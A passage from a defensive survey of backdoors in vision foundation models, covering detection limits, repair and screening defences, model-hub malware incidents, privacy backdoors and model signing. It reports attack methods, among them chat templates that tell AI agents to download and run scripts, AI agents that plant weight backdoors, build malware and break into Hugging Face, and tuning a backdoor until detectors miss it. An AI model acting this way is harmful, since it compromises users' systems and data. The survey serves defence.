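Nobody has proved that a backdoor in a foundation model such as CLIP or DINOv2 can be hidden from an inspector who has the weights. The 2022 proofs require a single hidden layer with weights from a known random distribution. CLIP and DINOv2 have many layers, and training sets the weights in all of them. The signature method is more general, and a provider could probably add a similar check to an encoder. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the check is explicit in the weights and easy to find there. So a signature backdoor is a greater danger to people who use a model through an online service than to those who download the file.

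Later constructions come closer, but none of them covers a standard CLIP or DINOv2 encoder:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee to general networks by scrambling them cryptographically. The scrambling is far too slow for practical use, and the honest models need it as well.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Their backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one with almost the same output, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell the two kinds of model apart. CLIP and DINOv2 learn their first layer, so the proof doesn't apply to them.
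- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, backdoor finished image classifiers, including vision transformers. They change only the classification layers and leave the encoder alone.

The method of Choudhary and colleagues is therefore more relevant to someone who downloads a finished classifier, such as one of the wildlife models, than to someone who downloads DINOv2. The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a version of the original to which the attacker has added random noise, and Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. Their own attack on ResNet and transformer classifiers avoids this comparison, but they only conjecture that the attack is undetectable.

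The limit mainly concerns dishonest providers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who acts only through the labels of poisoned data can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to recover. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from the attacker's examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. But someone inspecting a downloaded model rarely has any examples of triggered inputs, which limits how much this result helps. The proof also doesn't directly cover poisoned images without labels, and Kaneko tested it on language models.

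### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 1% of the encoders on a download site have a backdoor, and all the attackers used the kinds of attack in DECREE's test. At the error rates from that test, a clean scan would lower the chance that an encoder has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.01%. If half the attackers used DRUPE instead, the chance after a clean scan would be about 0.5%. If they all did, it would stay at about 1%. Attackers can also run DECREE themselves and keep altering an encoder until it passes.

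A positive result can also be wrong. Clean encoders are so much more common than backdoored ones that only about 36% of flagged encoders would have a backdoor, even if every attacker used an attack that DECREE can detect.

DECREE is still worth running on a ResNet version of CLIP, because it takes little time and catches patch backdoors made with published tools such as BadEncoder. Some evidence supports using CLIP-Inspector on other versions of CLIP, provided the user can list the classes an attacker might target. A scan that finds no backdoor in DINOv2 is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. None of the three studies tested DINOv2, so nobody knows what score a clean copy would get from DECREE or whether 0.1 is the right threshold.

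## Can a suspect model be made safe to use?

Someone who can't rule out a backdoor in a downloaded encoder may still want to use it. They can try to remove the backdoor by changing the weights or training a new model from the old one, or they can leave the encoder alone and check each image for signs of a trigger. Changing the model only has to be done once, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Screening adds work for every image, and each false alarm means an ordinary image is rejected or altered.

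### Distillation

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Saha and colleagues proposed it as a defence against their own patch attack. They reason that if a teacher can recognise 100 kinds of object, and a student with random starting weights is trained on pictures of only 99, the student should learn little about the last kind. Likewise, it should learn little about a trigger that never appears in its training images.

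When the teacher is an ordinary classifier, the student copies its class probabilities. An encoder doesn't produce any, so Saha and colleagues use a method called CompRess, which trains the student to copy similarities between images. For each image, CompRess measures how similar the teacher's embedding is to its embeddings of some random "anchor" images, and converts the similarities into probabilities. It does the same with the student's embeddings, using the same anchors, and adjusts the student until the two sets of probabilities agree. If the teacher places a spaniel near other dogs and far from trucks, the student learns to do so too.

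To distil a suspect model, the user needs a small set of clean, unlabelled images. Saha and colleagues report that distillation neutralised their attack. They assume that a small set is enough to preserve accuracy, which seems optimistic for CLIP or DINOv2, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on those images. If the user gathers the images from the same part of the web as the provider did, some may also contain the trigger, and distillation would then pass the backdoor to the student.

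MIMIC is a more selective form of distillation. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to suppress backdoor features while the student learns. The repair may not last if the user fine-tunes the model again, as Jin and colleagues found with Poison-then-Hide.

### Retraining CLIP on clean pairs

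CleanCLIP continues the suspect model's contrastive training on clean image-caption pairs. Like ordinary fine-tuning, this weakens the backdoor only as a side effect, and the BadCLIP attack largely survives it.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) compared CleanCLIP with their own defence in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 CLIP on data with 10% of the images poisoned, then applied each defence. The table gives their results in percent on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

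| Attack | Success before | Success after CleanCLIP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 93.2 | 9.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Faint overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 57.7 | 53.4 |
| BadCLIP | 98.8 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Physical object | 99.8 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| Correctly labelled poisons | 99.9 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 50.1 |
| TrojVQA | 97.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 57.7 |

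(TrojVQA is an attack first designed for models that answer questions about images.)

CleanCLIP therefore deals fairly well with simple triggers and poorly with the rest. The strength of the backdoor matters too. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 5% of the images instead of 10%, the physical trigger's success rate after CleanCLIP was 31%, half the rate at 10%. On STL-10 the loss of clean accuracy was larger, between 3 and 11 points. Accuracy on Imagenette is strangely low for ten easy classes even before any defence. The poisoned fine-tuning may have damaged these models in other ways, so I would treat the exact figures with caution.

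### Training a clean classifier from untrusted parts

Distillation and CleanCLIP both require clean data and enough computing power to train an encoder. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a user with neither, who can train only the last few layers and whose own labelled images may also be poisoned.

Older defences can fail when a user builds on a downloaded encoder. One trains a model briefly, on the assumption that networks learn backdoor features before ordinary ones, and then trains a second model to differ from the first. With a BadEncoder encoder and the same trigger in the user's traffic-sign data, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%, but only once clean accuracy had fallen from 79% to 54%. With a DRUPE encoder, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time when accuracy was down to 39%. The assumption about learning speed holds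 when a user trains a whole network on poisoned data, but it is unreliable when the encoder arrives with its features already formed.

Another defence removes the channels (groups of weights that detect a feature) whose output could change most in response to a small change in the input. In an encoder attacked with DRUPE, the trigger did not reliably use these channels. No pruning setting gave both high accuracy and a low attack success rate.

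Zhang and colleagues' own method, T-Core, searches for parts of the data and the model that are probably clean, and builds on those:

1. For each class, it picks a few trusted images. An image qualifies if it lies in the largest cluster of its class at every layer examined, and if its nearest neighbours stay much the same from layer to layer.
2. It trains the model to forget these images while learning the rest. Other images that the model now gets badly wrong probably resemble the trusted ones, so they join the trusted set.
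3. It makes the encoder forget and then recover what it knows about the trusted set, and uses the changes to decide which channels to keep.
4. It trains the classifier on the trusted images and channels, and gradually admits more images.

The method needs no outside data, but it can be slow and assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in each class. Zhang and colleagues report that none of 14 older defences matched it across five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets. They left out methods that screen inputs, which they say can require up to a hundred times as much processing per image and often balance safety and accuracy poorly.

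### DeDe

Most screening methods look for a mismatch between a picture and its embedding, such as a stop sign whose embedding describes a priority sign.

DeDe trains a decoder on clean images to rebuild a picture from its embedding, with some help from visible patches of the original. Its error on an image x is

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\,\big\lVert M \odot \big(x - g(x_{\text{vis}},\, z)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

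where z is the suspect encoder's embedding, x_vis is the visible part, g is the decoder, and M marks the hidden pixels. If the embedding describes a priority sign, the decoder should rebuild the hidden parts of a stop sign badly, and a large error marks the image as suspicious.

The visible patches are the weak point, because a decoder given enough of the original image can rebuild it with little use of the embedding. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 32 × 32-pixel images of traffic signs. As the trigger shrank, the rebuilt images looked more like the originals. With a 4-pixel trigger, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but DeDe ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one in only 82% of pairs.

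DeDe also works poorly on larger pictures. Its designers tested it at 64 × 64 pixels, but Chen and colleagues found it little better than guessing against most attacks at 224 × 224. In *The Platonic Defense*, they also tried to turn it into a repair method by adjusting the embedding until the picture could be rebuilt well. This could stop the attack, but a bad reconstruction shows only that an embedding is wrong, not what it should be, and the classifier then gave the right answer for at most 0.2% of triggered images.

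### BackdoorIDS

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only the encoder and the image in question. It divides the image into 256 patches and covers them one at a time, in random order, until three quarters are covered. At each step, it computes the embedding of the partly covered image.

As more of a clean image is covered, its embedding changes steadily. The embedding of a triggered image hardly changes at first, because the encoder is responding almost entirely to the trigger. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder starts responding to the rest of the image and the embedding changes abruptly.

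To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS takes the first k embeddings (five by default) and calculates a radius

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\big(1-\cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

where e_i is the embedding at step i and s is a scaling factor, set to 50 for CLIP. A clustering program then links embeddings that lie within this radius of one another, and more than one cluster means a suspected trigger. Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered stop sign differ by 0.002 on average. The radius is 0.1, and a later jump of 0.6 splits the sequence in two. If those of a clean stop sign differ by 0.01, the radius is 0.5, and ordinary drift stays within it.

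| Attack | Triggered images caught (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8 | 17.4 | 79.1 → 65.7 |
| DRUPE | 82.8 | 19.2 | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8 | 25.8 | 61.4 → 46.9 |

The accuracy after screening counts every rejected clean image as an error. These false alarms are a serious drawback when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 contains a trigger, the rates in the last row mean that about 258 of the 1,000 are rejected, and only one of those is an attack. Huang and colleagues also found that a larger k brings false alarms close to zero while still catching more attacks than older methods. A larger k would therefore suit most users better than the default.

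Screening took about 0.2 seconds per image with CLIP. With the same CLIP transformer, detection failed once the JPEG quality setting fell below 40. Huang and colleagues also ran DeDe, which caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggers. On BadVision, an attack on a multimodal assistant, DeDe caught only 7% of triggers and flagged 30% of clean images, while BackdoorIDS caught 97% of triggers and flagged 24% of clean images.

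### DEFUSE

DEFUSE comes largely from the team that devised the noisy-alignment attack. Like DeDe, it rebuilds the image from the embedding, but it compares what the two pictures show and ignores differences in individual pixels. Chen and colleagues adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to accept the suspect encoder's embedding in place of a text prompt. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, then compares the original with the generated picture:

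$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\; \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

Here f is the suspect encoder, G is the generator and φ is DINOv2. If a trigger makes f encode a dog image as a banana, G generates an image of a banana, and the score is low. By default, DEFUSE flags images that score below 0.1.

Across seven attacks, Chen and colleagues' DEFUSE caught 76% to 98% of triggered images, and 77% to 92% of the images it flagged had a trigger. The scores of the weakest rival methods suggest that half the test images were triggered. If so, DEFUSE flagged roughly 8% to 23% of clean images, which is somewhat better than the default BackdoorIDS.

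A provider could also use DEFUSE to clean a training set, where poisons are much rarer. In a test where 1% of the images were poisoned and DEFUSE could discard up to 10% of the set, it found 93% of the poisons from the original CLIP attack, and the retrained model no longer had the backdoor. It found only 44% of those from the patch attack on image-only training, and retraining lowered that attack's success rate only from 51% to 49%. Training an extra classifier with 10,000 clean images raised the share found to over 99% for every attack in this test.

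An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise to a triggered image to make the reconstruction look right. This attack lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs to 78%, but adding random noise to blur the attacker's noise brought it back to 90%.

### Repainting suspicious regions

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, CLIPGuard, tries to remove the trigger from the picture. It covers each cell of a grid in turn and measures how far CLIP's embedding moves. Around the most sensitive cells, a segmentation model outlines separate regions, and an inpainting program replaces each region with plausible background. CLIPGuard then scores the region by

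$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\Delta e + \beta\,\Delta \mathrm{sim}$$

where Δe is how far the embedding moved after the repainting and Δsim is how much less the image now resembles the text labels that CLIP had preferred. If a banana patch made CLIP answer "banana", repainting it should change both a great deal. Regions above a threshold stay repainted.

CLIPGuard cut the attack success rate to between 1% and 6% across seven attacks and two datasets, and lowered clean accuracy by up to about 7 points. It took 0.16 seconds per STL-10 image and just under a second per Imagenette image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy include faint overlays that cover the whole picture, and CLIPGuard also did well on these. That is hard to explain, since repainting a few regions should leave most of an overlay in place. One of the seven attacks isn't a backdoor, because it misleads a clean CLIP by putting written words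 in the image.

### Comparing a suspect encoder with trusted ones

The Platonic Representation Defense takes its name from the hypothesis that large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing which images different encoders treat as neighbours. Trained models agreed substantially, even when trained by different methods. Untrained copies of the same networks scored below 0.01 on the same measure, so the agreement comes from training. If several encoders represent an image as a stop sign and the suspect encoder represents it as a priority sign, tampering is a plausible explanation.

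It isn't possible to compare the embeddings directly, because each encoder has its own number of values and its own arrangement of them. Chen and colleagues therefore train a small network for the suspect encoder. It receives the suspect's embedding and those of K trusted references, by default DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a successor to CLIP-style models. It translates them all into a common form and calculates an energy E:

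$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(h^{s}, h^{r_k}\big) + \beta$$

where h^s and h^{r_k} are the translated embeddings of the suspect and of reference k, and training sets α and β. Low energy means agreement. With α = 10 and β = −5, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two references give an energy of −3.5. Similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 give +3.5.

Training needs only clean images without labels. For a matched example, all the embeddings come from one image. For a mismatched example, the training code swaps in embeddings from other images. With M mismatched examples for each matched one, the loss is

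$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(-E_{\text{match}}) - \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\big(1-\sigma(-E_m)\big)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the example above, the network would give the first set a 97% chance of being a match and the second a 3% chance.

A second version repairs the embedding, so the user doesn't have to reject the image. Its network learns to remove random noise from the suspect model's clean embeddings, with the reference embeddings as a guide. At test time, the network moves a triggered image's embedding in 20 steps towards one that fits the reference embeddings.

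### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible energy function separates matched from mismatched examples by at least a certain amount on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^\star] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^\star] \;\ge\; I(Z^s; Z^r)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect model's embeddings and those of the references. The gap widens as the references provide more information about what the suspect model should output. If they provided none, there would be no useful guarantee.

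A second result turns the average gap into an error rate. If the trained network has a gap of γ and the user sets the threshold halfway, the chance of missing a mismatch and the chance of a false alarm are each at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

where κ describes how widely the energies scatter around their averages. The bound is very sensitive to κ. For a gap of 3.2, about what Chen and colleagues measured in two cases, it is 0.6% if κ is 0.5 and 28% if κ is 1.

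Both results concern mismatched pairs, in which the suspect's embedding comes from a randomly chosen clean image unrelated to the one given to the references. A backdoor can produce a similar mismatch. If the trigger gives a stop sign the embedding of a real truck, the combination looks much like a truck paired at random with a stop sign. But the proof doesn't cover two other kinds of attack. An attacker could choose a target class close to the true one, such as Rottweiler for a picture of a Doberman, so that the false embedding is partly consistent with the references. An attacker who knows the references could also train the backdoor to keep the energy as low as possible while still changing the answer.

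In the experiments on real backdoors, a triggered image had higher energy than a clean one in about 94% of pairs. The figure was only 76% for adversarial noise, which pushes embeddings in directions unlike those of any random image. The paper also lists scores above 99.8% for two of the backdoor attacks, apparently measured on mismatched pairs.

### Results on fourteen attacks

Chen and colleagues tested nine backdoors and five kinds of adversarial noise. Seven of the backdoors, including BadEncoder, DRUPE, CTRL and CorruptEncoder, were in a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder. They planted these seven by further training an already pre-trained DINO, rather than by poisoning its pre-training.

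Repair cut the average success rate of these seven attacks from 99.2% to 3.4%. It raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean images slightly, to 77.5%. For two backdoors in CLIP, repair cut the success rate to zero and left accuracy at 64.0% on clean images and 54.8% on triggered ones. Adversarial noise still caused errors on 36% of images.

Noisy alignment was the hardest backdoor to defend against and still succeeded 18% of the time. Training the detector and the repair network together cut this to 4%, but slightly reduced accuracy on one of the CLIP attacks. The user has to run the reference encoders on every image as well as the repair steps, so the defence takes considerably more computation than using the suspect encoder alone.

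### Why not use the trusted encoder instead?

A user who has DINOv2 and trusts it could build on it directly. In the experiments above, this would have been the better choice, since the repaired DINO reached 77.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe, while the largest DINOv2 reaches 86.5%. Someone with a suspect CLIP could likewise switch to SigLIP2, which also has a text encoder.

Switching is harder when other parts of a system depend on the suspect's embeddings. A company may have stored millions of them in a search index, or connected the encoder to a language model that would need retraining. The suspect may also be a specialist, trained on tissue samples for instance, that no general encoder can replace. In that case, the references are likely to provide less information about what the specialist should output. This lower mutual information reduces the guaranteed gap, so the defence offers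 a weaker guarantee to users who need it more because they can't switch to a general encoder.

References can also share the suspect's backdoor. Companies that train their encoders separately still collect data from the same web, so an attacker who buys expired domains may poison several companies' data at once. If the suspect and the references have all learned the same trigger, they will agree on inputs that contain it and the energy will stay low. A fine-tuned model can also inherit a backdoor from its base model, so DINOv2 would be a poor reference for the British wildlife classifier, which descends from it.

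Chen and colleagues tested tampered references using four encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP2, AIMv2 (which learned by generating images and text) and VLM2Vec (which takes its embeddings from a vision-language model).

| Tampered references | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP2 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 52.6 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.3 | 70.3 |
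| All four | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The repaired embedding evidently follows the references, SigLIP2 most of all. In one case, the attack succeeded 70% of the time even with two clean references. The default version uses only DINOv2 and SigLIP2, so in that case it would have no clean reference. Using references trained by different methods should help somewhat, since false captions, for example, could plant a backdoor in SigLIP2 but not in DINOv2. DEFUSE similarly relies on DINOv2 to evaluate its reconstructions.

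### How the methods compare

| Method | What the user needs | Reported result | Known failures and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Suspect's embeddings, clean images | Neutralised the plain patch attack | May lose abilities that the clean images don't cover |
| MIMIC | Suspect encoder, clean images | Poison-then-Hide below 4% | Up to 47% after more fine-tuning |
| CleanCLIP | CLIP's weights, clean image-caption pairs | 9% success left for a simple patch on Imagenette | 61% left for BadCLIP; costs 1 to 11 points of accuracy |
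| T-Core | Encoder's weights, the user's own labelled images | Beat 14 older defences | Assumes most images in each class are clean; slow |
| DeDe | Embeddings, clean images | Caught 89% of BadEncoder triggers | Small triggers, large images |
| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings only | Caught 83% to 97% | Flags 17% to 28% of clean images by default; heavy JPEG compression |
| DEFUSE | Embeddings, clean images, image generator, DINOv2 | Caught 76% to 98% | Missed over half the poisons from some attacks when only 1% of the data was poisoned |
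| CLIPGuard | CLIP's embeddings, segmentation and inpainting models | 1% to 6% success left | Threshold depends on the dataset; up to a second per image |
| Platonic Representation Defense | Embeddings, clean images, trusted encoders | 3.4% success left on DINO, none on CLIP | Noisy alignment (18%), tampered references |

The rows don't give a fair ranking. The results for T-Core and the last four methods come from the teams that designed them, while those for CleanCLIP, DeDe and MIMIC come from teams testing something else they had developed. The attacks also differ, and none of the tests of BackdoorIDS, DEFUSE, CLIPGuard or the Platonic Representation Defense included Poison-then-Hide.

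## What does downloading from a trusted provider protect against?

Many users download their models from a hub, a website where anyone with an account can publish one. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models and is used by more than 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Attackers publish malicious models there, but the cases that investigators have confirmed involve program code and text templates, not backdoors learned in the weights.

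### Incidents on model hubs

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 of Hugging Face's public model repositories (the folders of files that make up published models). *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious and that users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The number of people affected may be lower, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

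All five were language models in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. One attacker hid a Windows program for remote control at the end of the model file, then changed the model's chat template, a small program that prepares the text the model reads. The new template added an instruction for the model to start each answer with a command that would launch the hidden program. The other attacker's template checked the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it was there, added an instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

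That second template works much like a backdoor, since a trigger activates it. But anyone can read a template, and replacing it removes the problem. Malspark's cleaning tool leaves the weights unchanged, so a learned backdoor would remain. The scan didn't test for learned backdoors, so its count of five doesn't indicate how many exist.

Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

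The security company JFrog reported a different case on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake models whose files stole passwords and access keys from any computer that loaded them. An AI agent built them and leaked its own keys when it tested the first one. A later fake contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

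A repository can also contain Python files that the user's software runs while loading the model, normally only with the user's permission. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that let a repository run code without that permission in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for code and loaded it in separate steps, so an attacker could name the file in a way the check missed or add the code just after the check. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026. The company that found them also reported a similar flaw in transformers, another Hugging Face library.

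There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker distributing a model with a learned backdoor. The public examples are demonstrations by researchers. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes one by the company ProjectDiscovery, which used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in a small language model. When the trigger appeared in the model's input while it was working as a coding agent, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys.

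The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers aren't doing this, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and existing detectors miss many kinds. Comparing a suspect model with the original doesn't always help, since many published models differ from their originals for known reasons. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) points to more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and a backdoor added in the same edit would be hard to tell apart from the advertised change.

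### Why the source matters

Altering a finished model is cheap. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes TrojanMaxxing, an experiment in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook asked AI agents to backdoor five models that process both images and text. The agents edited the weights directly, without retraining the models, and changed as little as 0.0003% of them. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the best worked every time. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by changing a handful of its neurons.

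Testing the model offers limited protection because current detectors have weaknesses and the result can depend on the computer that runs the test. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a language model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA processor but, with identical weights, ran an attacker's command on an Apple one. The two chips round numbers slightly differently, and the researchers had trained the model so that this difference triggered the command. A company that tested such a model in its data centre and then installed it on laptops could miss the backdoor.

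If many people could have tampered with a model and the user can't detect the tampering, the sensible course is to limit who has had the chance. Markovic reports guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that users should establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. Users can check the source without knowing the trigger. One encoder can feed dozens of products, so checking its source once helps protect all of them.

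Jia and colleagues acknowledge that BadEncoder only threatens people who get an encoder from an untrusted source. But the company that trained the encoder may be such a source. An official download rules out tampering by a third party, but the user still has to trust the company.

### Models that leak the user's data

A malicious base model can also reveal what data a user fine-tuned it on. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024) planted this weakness in CLIP. Unlike the backdoors discussed so far, it has no trigger and isn't meant to cause wrong answers.

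Suppose an attacker has some patients' scans and wants to know whether a hospital used them for training. Finding this out is called membership inference. It works to some extent on ordinary models, because a model is usually more confident about examples it has trained on. The attacker can make the difference larger by further training a clean CLIP, before the hospital downloads it, to lower

$$\frac{\alpha}{|A|}\sum_{(x,y)\in A}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\;-\;\frac{1-\alpha}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

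Here f is the model, ℓ is the classification loss for image x with label y, A is a set of ordinary images, T is the set of scans the attacker targets, and α balances the two parts. The first part keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The minus sign on the second part makes the model unusually bad at classifying the scans in T.

The hospital then fine-tunes the model. The model learns the right answers for any scans in T that are among the hospital's training images, and remains bad at the rest. The attacker only has to send each scan in T to the finished system and check the confidence of each answer.

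Wen and colleagues tested this with 1,000 target images and a ViT-B/32 CLIP model. The user fine-tuned the whole model on a random half of each dataset. The table shows the share of target images in the user's training data that the attacker correctly identified, with the threshold set so that the attacker wrongly flagged 1% of the other images.

| Dataset | Identified, clean base model (%) | Identified, altered base model (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning, clean → altered (%) |
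|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 84.4 → 83.4 |
| ImageNet | 18.8 | 50.3 | 75.0 → 74.8 |

If 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet targets were in the training data, the attacker would correctly identify about 94 of them with a clean base model and about 250 with the altered one. In both cases, the attacker would also wrongly identify about five of the other 500 as training data.

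For language models, Wen and colleagues did the opposite and made the model memorise the target records in advance. Fine-tuning then reinforced its memory of the target records that were in the user's data, while its memory of the others faded. When the records were made-up names, addresses and phone numbers, the share identified rose from 24% to 96%.

These attacks require the attacker to have the records already. Wen and colleagues mention a related attack by Feng and Tramèr that reconstructs the user's training data, but the attacker needs the weights of the fine-tuned model. This attack therefore poses a greater risk to people who publish their fine-tuned models than to those who only let others query them.

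Fine-tuning does not defend against this attack, because it creates the difference that the attacker measures. Searching for triggers would not help either. Before fine-tuning, a user could compare the downloaded model with the official copy on their own images and might notice if the download did much worse on some of them, but it is simpler to use the official copy from the start.

### What each measure proves

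A checksum is a hash of the model file. The user calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the provider published. If they match, the user has the same file that the provider hashed. An attacker who can replace a file on a hub may also be able to replace a checksum shown beside it, so the user should get the checksum from somewhere else, such as the provider's own website.

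A digital signature shows who approved the file. The provider creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification that applies this to models. OpenSSF is a foundation that works on the security of open-source software.

A model usually consists of several files, and an attack can be in any of them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool therefore hashes every file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. The provider signs the manifest. If anyone later changes a weight, a template or a line of code, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails.

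The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool in which the user enters the signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. The attacker who hid a Windows program in GGUF files could have added a valid signature to them, and so could the creators of a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. A familiar name and a high download count are poor substitutes for checking the signer. According to Claw Times, the security company HiddenLayer found that the fake repository showed 244,000 downloads, although the attackers may have inflated the number.

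Signing is still far from universal. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's hub, Kaggle, has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Hugging Face allows uploaders to sign with their own keys, but few have done so, probably because managing keys is inconvenient. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record any unsigned model as an open risk.

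Ideally, the provider signs the model files before uploading them and keeps the signing key off the hub. An intruder who breaks into the hub and replaces the files then can't forge the provider's signature. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that in July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials.

**Safe file formats.** Safetensors, a common format for model weights, stores only numbers and their descriptions, so loading the weights can't start a program. Its loader also rejects files with extra data at the end, where the GGUF attacker hid the Windows program. Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, block code in pickle files by default. These measures don't protect against malicious templates or Python files stored next to the weights, or against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

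Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but its scanners missed two malicious models described in heise online's *Hugging Face*. In May 2026, Ali found another malicious model that the site had flagged as unsafe but still let people download (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026). Microsoft scans the most prominent models on its own platform for malware. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats backdoors in the weights as a separate and subtler problem, because the model contains no malicious code to find.

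An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including the sources of its training data. It contains only what the provider chose to write down, and even an accurate entry such as "public web images" doesn't show whether some of those images were poisoned. The record is more useful after someone discovers an attack. For example, if an attacker is found to have bought expired domains that a dataset links to, users can check which models were trained on that dataset.

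Changes made to a model after it is downloaded often go unrecorded. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that compares two models' design and weights to determine whether they share an origin. The tool could help confirm that the British wildlife classifier descends from DINOv2. But a backdoored copy of DINOv2 also descends from DINOv2, so shared origin doesn't prove that a model is free of backdoors.

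### What governments recommend, and which attackers it stops

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in eight countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The agencies recommend using trusted and reputable providers as a simple and effective precaution, but warn that this "does not eliminate all risk". They also recommend safe file formats, bills of materials, and a register of the exact model versions that an organisation has tested and approved. As the agencies point out for data, checking a checksum or signature can reveal only changes made after publication, and this is also true for models.

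The agencies also suggest fine-tuning, pruning or compressing a model to disrupt anything hidden in it, but they claim only that this can reduce some attacks. The BadCLIP and Poison-then-Hide experiments support this caution, since both backdoors often survived further training.

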